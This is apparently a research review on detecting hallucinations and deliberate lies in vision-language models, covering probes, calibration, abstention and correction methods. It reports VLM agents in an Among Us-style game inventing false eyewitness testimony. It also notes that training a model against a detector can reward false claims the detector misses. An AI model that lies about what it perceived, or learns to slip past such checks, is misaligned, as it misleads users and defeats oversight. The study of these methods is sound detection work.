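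VLMs make deliberate false claims about what they saw when a task rewards it. In *Lies We Can See*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues (2026) had VLM agents play a version of the game Among Us inside Minecraft, in which hidden "imposters" kill other players and then try to persuade the rest that they are innocent. Some imposters invented eyewitness testimony against innocent players. The researchers identified these lies from the agents' behaviour and private notes, without using probes. With only a first-person view, the imposters killed nobody in ten games, so the main experiments also gave the agents a map of the players' positions. Their false testimony may therefore have contradicted the map rather than anything they had perceived in an image.

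### What a visual lie detector would have to show

Suppose a VLM is helping to sell a bicycle, and the photograph shows that the bicycle has no front light. A buyer asks whether it has one, and the model says yes. This could be a lie or an ordinary hallucination, since many bicycles have lights.

To show that the model lied, a researcher first has to check what it perceived. The model should say there is no light when asked in several neutral wordings, choose correctly between pictures with and without one, and change its answer when someone edits a light into the photograph. Using the probe under test as evidence of what the model perceived would make the argument circular. Putting the image before the instruction to sell also helps, because the instruction then cannot affect the hidden states at the image tokens.

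Next, the model has to assert the opposite to someone who is meant to believe it. The detector should flag this case and none of the others below.

| Case | Neutral question | Claim to score | Mismatch signal | Lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | "No light" | "It has a light", told to a buyer | Fires | Fires |
| Fiction | "No light" | "It has a light", in a story the user asked for | Fires | Silent |
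| Prior override | "It has a light", although the evidence against it is encoded | The same | Fires | Silent |
| Misperception | "It has a light", because the encoder missed the gap | The same | Silent | Silent |

A good mismatch signal passes the misperception test because it does not fire when the model has encoded no evidence against its claim. The prior override is a harder test, since the signal should fire even though the model gives the same answer when it has no reason to deceive. A detector that flags overrides may be very useful, but it detects hallucinations rather than lies. LLaVA's 39 false answers about lamps count as hallucinations because it gave them in response to a neutral question.

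The claims should use the same words in every case, as in the comparison by Al Zami and colleagues, and the test should include incentives absent from the detector's training data. Researchers should also set the threshold using honest mistakes as well as correct answers. Suppose that 10,000 answers include 500 honest mistakes and 10 lies. A detector that flags 73% of lies, 1% of correct answers and 30% of honest mistakes would flag about 250 answers, of which roughly 150 would be honest mistakes and seven would be lies.

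## Trials of use: flagging, abstaining and correcting

When hallucinations are rare, even a good detector can raise mostly false alarms. Before acting on a flag, a user needs to know how likely the flagged claim is to be false, and AUROC does not give that probability.

### From a flag to a probability

Bayes' rule gives it in terms of odds:

$$\underbrace{\frac{P(\text{false}\mid\text{flag})}{P(\text{true}\mid\text{flag})}}_{\text{posterior odds}} = \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{false})}{P(\text{true})}}_{\text{prior odds}} \times \underbrace{\frac{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{false})}{P(\text{flag}\mid\text{true})}}_{\text{likelihood ratio}}$$

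The mismatch signal in the earlier worked example flags 60% of false claims and 10% of true ones, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 6. The absence of a flag has a ratio of 40/90, or 0.44. In that example, 25% of the yes answers were false, so the prior odds that a claim was false were 1:3. A flag raises those odds to 2:1, so 67% of flagged claims are false. If only 2% of claims are false, a flag raises the odds from 1:49 to 6:49, and 11% of flagged claims are false.

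| Share of claims that are false | Flagged claims that are false | Unflagged claims that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67% | 13% |
| 15% | 51% | 7% |
| 8% | 34% | 4% |
| 2% | 11% | 0.9% |

The two middle rows are realistic for captions. *HaloProbe* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2026) found that about 15% of the objects LLaVA-1.5 mentioned were not in the picture, compared with 8% for Qwen3-VL. If a developer moved this signal from the older model to the newer one and its likelihood ratio stayed the same, the share of flags that were correct would drop from a half to a third.

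### Ranking well with the wrong probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector that halved all its probabilities would keep its AUROC even though every probability would be wrong. Likewise, a detector fitted where 25% of claims are false will give a flagged claim a 67% chance of being false in a new setting where the true chance is 11%.

If only the base rate has changed, multiplying the stated odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones corrects them. But new pictures or prompts can also change the likelihood ratio, and then correcting the odds requires labelled claims from the new setting. A common method fits $\log\frac{p}{1-p} = as+b$ to those labels, where $s$ is the detector's score. As long as $a$ is positive, this changes the probabilities but not the ranking. When errors are rare, many labels are needed. At a base rate of 2%, 1,000 labelled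 claims contain only about 20 false ones, so an estimate that the signal flags 60% of them has a standard error of 11 percentage points.

*To See or To Please* tries an easier repair that needs no labels. The paper's two scores measure whether a model registers a black image and how much its word probabilities depend on the real one. When Hong and Quan moved to another benchmark, the share of Pixtral-12B's questions above both cut-offs fell from 79.9% to 66.5%. Setting new cut-offs at the same percentiles as before brought the share back to 79.0%. That was almost bound to happen, because matching percentiles fixes how many questions pass each cut-off. Without labels, the method can't show that a given score still means the same thing on the new benchmark.

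### A probability for each object

HaloProbe estimates the posterior for each object word in a caption, using two small networks that each predict whether the word is correct.

The main network, $f$, reads how strongly each of LLaVA-1.5's 1,024 attention heads attends to its favourite image patches, and how evenly, at the object's token and at the next one. It also receives measures of the model's confidence, the word's position and the number of times the caption has mentioned the object. Zohrabi and colleagues rebalance its training data so that correct and hallucinated words are equally common at each position and repetition count. Position is a strong clue by itself, and the rebalancing stops $f$ from relying on it. It also makes the prior odds equal to 1, so $f/(1-f)$ estimates a likelihood ratio. The second network, $g$, sees only position and repetition, and learns from the natural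 data how often such words are correct. Multiplying the odds gives the posterior $p$:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{g}{1-g}$$

On LLaVA-1.5, HaloProbe is 90.0% accurate, compared with about 84% for labeling every word correct, and its AUROC is 0.935. The reported recall of 95.8% is for correct objects, not hallucinated ones. Combined with the precision and accuracy, this recall implies that HaloProbe catches about 60% of hallucinated objects and wrongly flags about 4% of correct ones, so roughly three quarters of its flags are right.

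The internal features add some information beyond position. Replacing the attention and confidence features with noise lowered AUROC to 0.817. On test words rebalanced by position, $f$ alone still reached 0.877.

The same test shows that a detector can rank words well but have a badly placed cut-off. A version of $f$ trained on the natural data had almost the same AUROC on the rebalanced words, 0.876, but its accuracy was 72.5% instead of 77.6%.

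Zohrabi and colleagues also tested HaloProbe on hallucinated objects near the start of captions and correct objects near the end, the reverse of the usual pattern. Its accuracy was 62.3%, compared with 52.7% for a detector trained in the ordinary way. HaloProbe would therefore probably need a new $g$ for users who ask for small details first. The paper reports no calibration error, so it is unclear whether HaloProbe's probabilities are calibrated even on ordinary captions.

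### Deleting the suspect objects

Zohrabi and colleagues marked suspect objects in captions and had GPT-5 edit them out. The share of captions with at least one false object fell from 51.6% to 17.6% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 24.8% to 12.2% for Qwen3-VL.

The edits also removed mentions of real objects. LLaVA's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of real objects mentioned, stayed at 75. Since precision rose, that share must have fallen, from roughly 67% to 62%.

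The probe was also trained and tested on COCO photographs labelled by CHAIR, so it may have learned some of CHAIR's mistakes, such as treating any mention of an object in a caption as a claim that the object is present.

Zohrabi and colleagues also let the detector choose the final answer to POPE questions, which raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy from 86.8% to 90.7%. The correction mostly recovered overlooked objects and slightly increased hallucinations. Based on the reported precision and recall, the model recognised 88.1% of present objects instead of 78.7%, while false yeses rose from about 5.0% to 6.6% of absent objects. Discrimination still improved, with $d'$ rising from about 2.4 to 2.7.

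### Answering only half the questions

A system can also decline the questions it is most likely to get wrong. To test this, Hong and Quan ranked 1,000 questions by their two scores and kept each model's answers to the top half. This raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across nine models, from about 71% to 76%. Ranking by the score for dependence on the image alone raised it by 4.1 points, while keeping a random half lowered it by 0.2.

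The gain over a random half was 9.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but Llama-3.2-11B gained nothing and Pixtral-12B lost 0.7. Each accuracy rests on 500 answers and has a standard error of about two points, so the small differences mean little. Every model answered more than half the questions correctly, so a perfect ranking would have reached 100%. The scores closed about a sixth of the gap between a random half's accuracy and 100%. A random half is also an easy baseline. The model's own answer probability is a harder one, and it needs no extra runs with a black image.

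### Confident errors that do not move

Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, makes that comparison for a related signal. The method uses an object detector to find the part of the picture that the question is about, then blurs that part. The signal is the KL divergence between the model's next-word probabilities before and after the blurring. Across six models and three benchmarks, it was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of the questions.

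Zhang shows six questions that three models all answered incorrectly, each giving its wrong answer a probability above 0.99. Blurring the relevant region of the image barely changed their outputs. A threshold on answer probability would accept all of these answers, so a test that changes the image could in principle catch errors that the threshold misses.

In practice, a blur signal seldom helped by itself. It was best in only one of 18 combinations of model and benchmark, while answer probability was best in 10 and a mixture that included a blur signal was best in seven. Four of those seven mixtures also contained answer probability. Choosing the best signal after seeing the results also favours mixtures, because there are more of them.

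The region-blur signal did poorly on object presence, with an average AUROC on POPE of 0.50 over the six models, compared with 0.73 for answer probability. One reason may be that an absent object has no region to blur. The object detector failed to find a region for fewer than 3% of POPE questions. If half of the questions concerned absent objects, as is usual, the detector must have selected something else in most of those pictures. If a model still answers "yes" about a lamp after a vase is blurred, we learn little about whether it ignored its evidence.

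The signal did best when Zhang blurred the whole picture and tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on multiple-choice science and mathematics questions. The AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.85, but they are based on 46 and 34 questions and are the highest of 36 such results. For LLaVA-1.5 on mathematics, the AUROC was 0.29, so the model was wrong more often on the questions where blurring changed its output most. A developer who used one model's threshold for the other would make it abstain on the questions it was more likely to answer correctly.

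Park, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *VAUQ*, avoid the object detector by hiding the image patches that the model attended to most while answering. If $H$ is the average entropy of the answer's words with the full picture and $H_{\text{masked}}$ the entropy with those patches hidden, their score is

$$s = H - \alpha\,(H_{\text{masked}} - H)$$

A high score means the model was unsure, or that hiding the patches barely reduced its confidence. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. This score had the highest AUROC in 14 of 16 comparisons with eight other methods. On ViLP, which pairs ordinary pictures with ones that defy expectation, it reached 0.77 for LLaVA-1.5-7B, while the best alternative reached 0.64. The method also works when an object is absent, because the model always attends to something. But the study measures only how well the score ranks answers, so a user would still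 have to calibrate it and choose a cut-off.

### Pushing a model towards objecting

Instead of withholding an answer, a system can use the signal to change it. In the film study, where models rarely objected to false premises, Nguyen and colleagues fed a probe's output back into the choice of answer. Their method, probe-guided logit adjustment, has four steps:

1. A small network reads the hidden state at the best layer and estimates the probability $P$ that the premise is false. It trains on 500 of the 2,000 questions.
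2. The method measures the gap $\Delta$ between the highest logit among the four ordinary answers and the higher of the two objections' logits.
3. It adds a boost to both objections, with a small correction for any habitual preference between them:

$$\text{boost} = G\,(s\Delta+\delta), \qquad G = \sigma\big(\gamma(P^k-a)\big)$$

4. The model gives whichever option now has the highest logit.

The researchers try 162 combinations of the constants $s$, $\delta$, $\gamma$, $k$ and $a$ and keep the one with the best balanced accuracy, which is the average of accuracy on true premises and accuracy on false ones.

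If we ignore the correction between the objections and set $s=1$, an objection wins when $\Delta < \delta\,G/(1-G)$. The method therefore moves a threshold on the model's existing preference by an amount that depends on the probe's output. With $\delta=5$ and the steepest gate in the grid, the threshold is 0.7 when the probe's output indicates with full confidence that the premise is true, and 5 when it indicates with full confidence that the premise is false. With the softest gate, the two thresholds are 4.3 and 7.1, so the objections get a large boost regardless of the probe's output.

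Balanced accuracy rose by 15.0 points on average over eight models, from 38.0% to 53.0%. The models rejected 54.3% of the false premises instead of about 11%, but their accuracy on questions with true premises fell from about 65% to 51.6%. Limiting that loss to 1 or 3 points reduced the gain, but limiting it to 10 points did not:

| Permitted loss of ordinary accuracy | Gain in balanced accuracy |
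|---|---|
| 1 point | 5.4 points |
| 3 points | 9.9 points |
| 10 points | 15.9 points |
| No limit | 15.0 points |

The figures with limits are a little odd. A search without a limit should do at least as well as one with a limit, apart from chance differences between the tuning and test questions. Also, ordinary accuracy under the 1-point limit averages 69.0%, several points higher than before the adjustment, but the paper describes such an improvement for only one model.

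### Would a constant boost do as well?

Nguyen and colleagues infer from these gains that the encoded mismatch signal is "actionable". Comparing the method with a constant boost that ignores the probe would test this, but the paper doesn't include that control in the main text or the appendices.

The control matters because balanced accuracy can rise without the model getting any better at telling true premises from false ones. In this benchmark, false premises about something visible always come with questions about something visible, and false premises about sound always come with questions about sound. A model could therefore object to every premise, choosing the objection by the type of question, and it would score 0% on true premises and 100% on false ones. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, a gain of 12 points.

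The gains under a limit seem to be better evidence, but a constant boost to objections could still explain some of the 9.9 points. If a boost produced objections at random, a loss of 3 points in ordinary accuracy would come with a gain of less than one point in balanced accuracy. A constant boost would instead first change the answers with the smallest lead over an objection. The model is probably wrong about many of those questions anyway, so objecting to them would reduce ordinary accuracy only slightly. The comparison has to be run to find out how much of the gain this explains.

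Two results suggest that the probe contributes less than the paper implies. First, Baichuan-Omni-1.5 had by far the most accurate probe, at 97%, but gained the least, 6.7 points. It would have gained nearly 20 points if it had objected whenever the probe flagged a premise and chosen between the two objections at random. The probe's accuracy is probably an artefact, but it should still help on the test questions because the artefact separates them. Second, the adjustment raised rejections most for audio, where the evidence for a real mismatch signal is weakest. Uni-MoE-2.0-Omni went from rejecting none of the false audio premises to rejecting 65.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary audio questions fell from 69.0% to 44.7%.

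Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that in seven of the eight models the adjustment moves the decision boundary towards rejection without improving perception. They present the adjustment as a diagnostic and did not test it on other data. A fair comparison would tune a constant boost on the same questions, then replace the probe with a classifier that uses only the question's text.

### Choosing the threshold by cost

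Even a well-calibrated probability does not settle when to act. Let $C_a$ be the cost of a needless intervention on a true claim, such as a wasted check, and $C_m$ the cost of letting a false claim through. Intervening has the lower expected cost when

$$p > \frac{C_a}{C_a+C_m}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the claim is false. If a missed falsehood costs nine times as much as a needless check, the threshold is 10%. At a base rate of 2%, the signal from the first table is then just good enough to use: flagged claims have an 11% chance of being false and unflagged ones 0.9%. At a base rate of 25%, even the unflagged claims have a 13% chance, so the user should check everything and the signal makes no difference. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is 50%, and the signal is useful at the higher base rate and useless at the lower one.

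The right threshold depends on the use. Deleting a doubtful mention of a vase from a holiday caption does almost no harm, but deleting a real fracture from an X-ray report could be worse than leaving in a false one. Balanced accuracy fixes this trade-off in advance by giving true and false premises equal weight, however rare false premises are in real users' questions.

### Training against the signal

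Hong and Quan tried something close to training a model until a detector stops flagging it. They took questions that their diagnostic had labelled as registered but fabricated, and used preference training to make Qwen2.5-VL-7B's reply to the real image more likely and its reply to the black image less likely. Made-up answers to black images rose from 45.8% to 99.7%, and accuracy fell by a point.

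They conclude that the model memorised the preferred text, but the faulty labels are a simpler explanation. The training pairs came from the earlier version of the diagnostic, which counted refusals as fabrications. On the test questions, about 65% of this model's replies labelled as fabrications were refusals. If the training questions were similar, most of the pairs taught the model not to say that the image was black.

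Even with accurate labels, training a model to lower a detector's score would reward it both for making fewer false claims and for making false claims that the detector misses. If the detector came to flag 10% of false claims and 10% of true ones, its likelihood ratio would be 1 and a flag would carry no information, but the drop in flags would still look like success.

A milder version of the problem arises without any training. Once HaloProbe has removed the objects it suspects from a caption, the false objects that remain are mostly ones it scored as correct, so running it again is little help in estimating how many there are. Developers who use one detector to correct or train a model need new human labels to check whether the false claims are gone, and preferably a second detector not used in the correction.
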